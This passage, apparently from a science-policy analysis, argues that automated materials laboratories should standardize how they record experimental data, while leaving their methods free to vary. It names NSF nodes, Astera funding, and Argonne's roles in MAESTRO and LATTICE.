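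The best compromise is probably to standardize the records and let the methods vary. Two laboratories can use different robots and still compare their polymers if both record the temperatures, times and failed attempts in the same form. NSF already allows nodes to have different instruments but requires them to develop common data standards, and Astera will help pay for that work. NSF also expects the nodes to work with government laboratories, but neither NSF nor the Department of Energy appears to have required the nodes and the testbeds to use the same standards. Argonne could try shared standards first, since it leads MAESTRO and is a partner in LATTICE.
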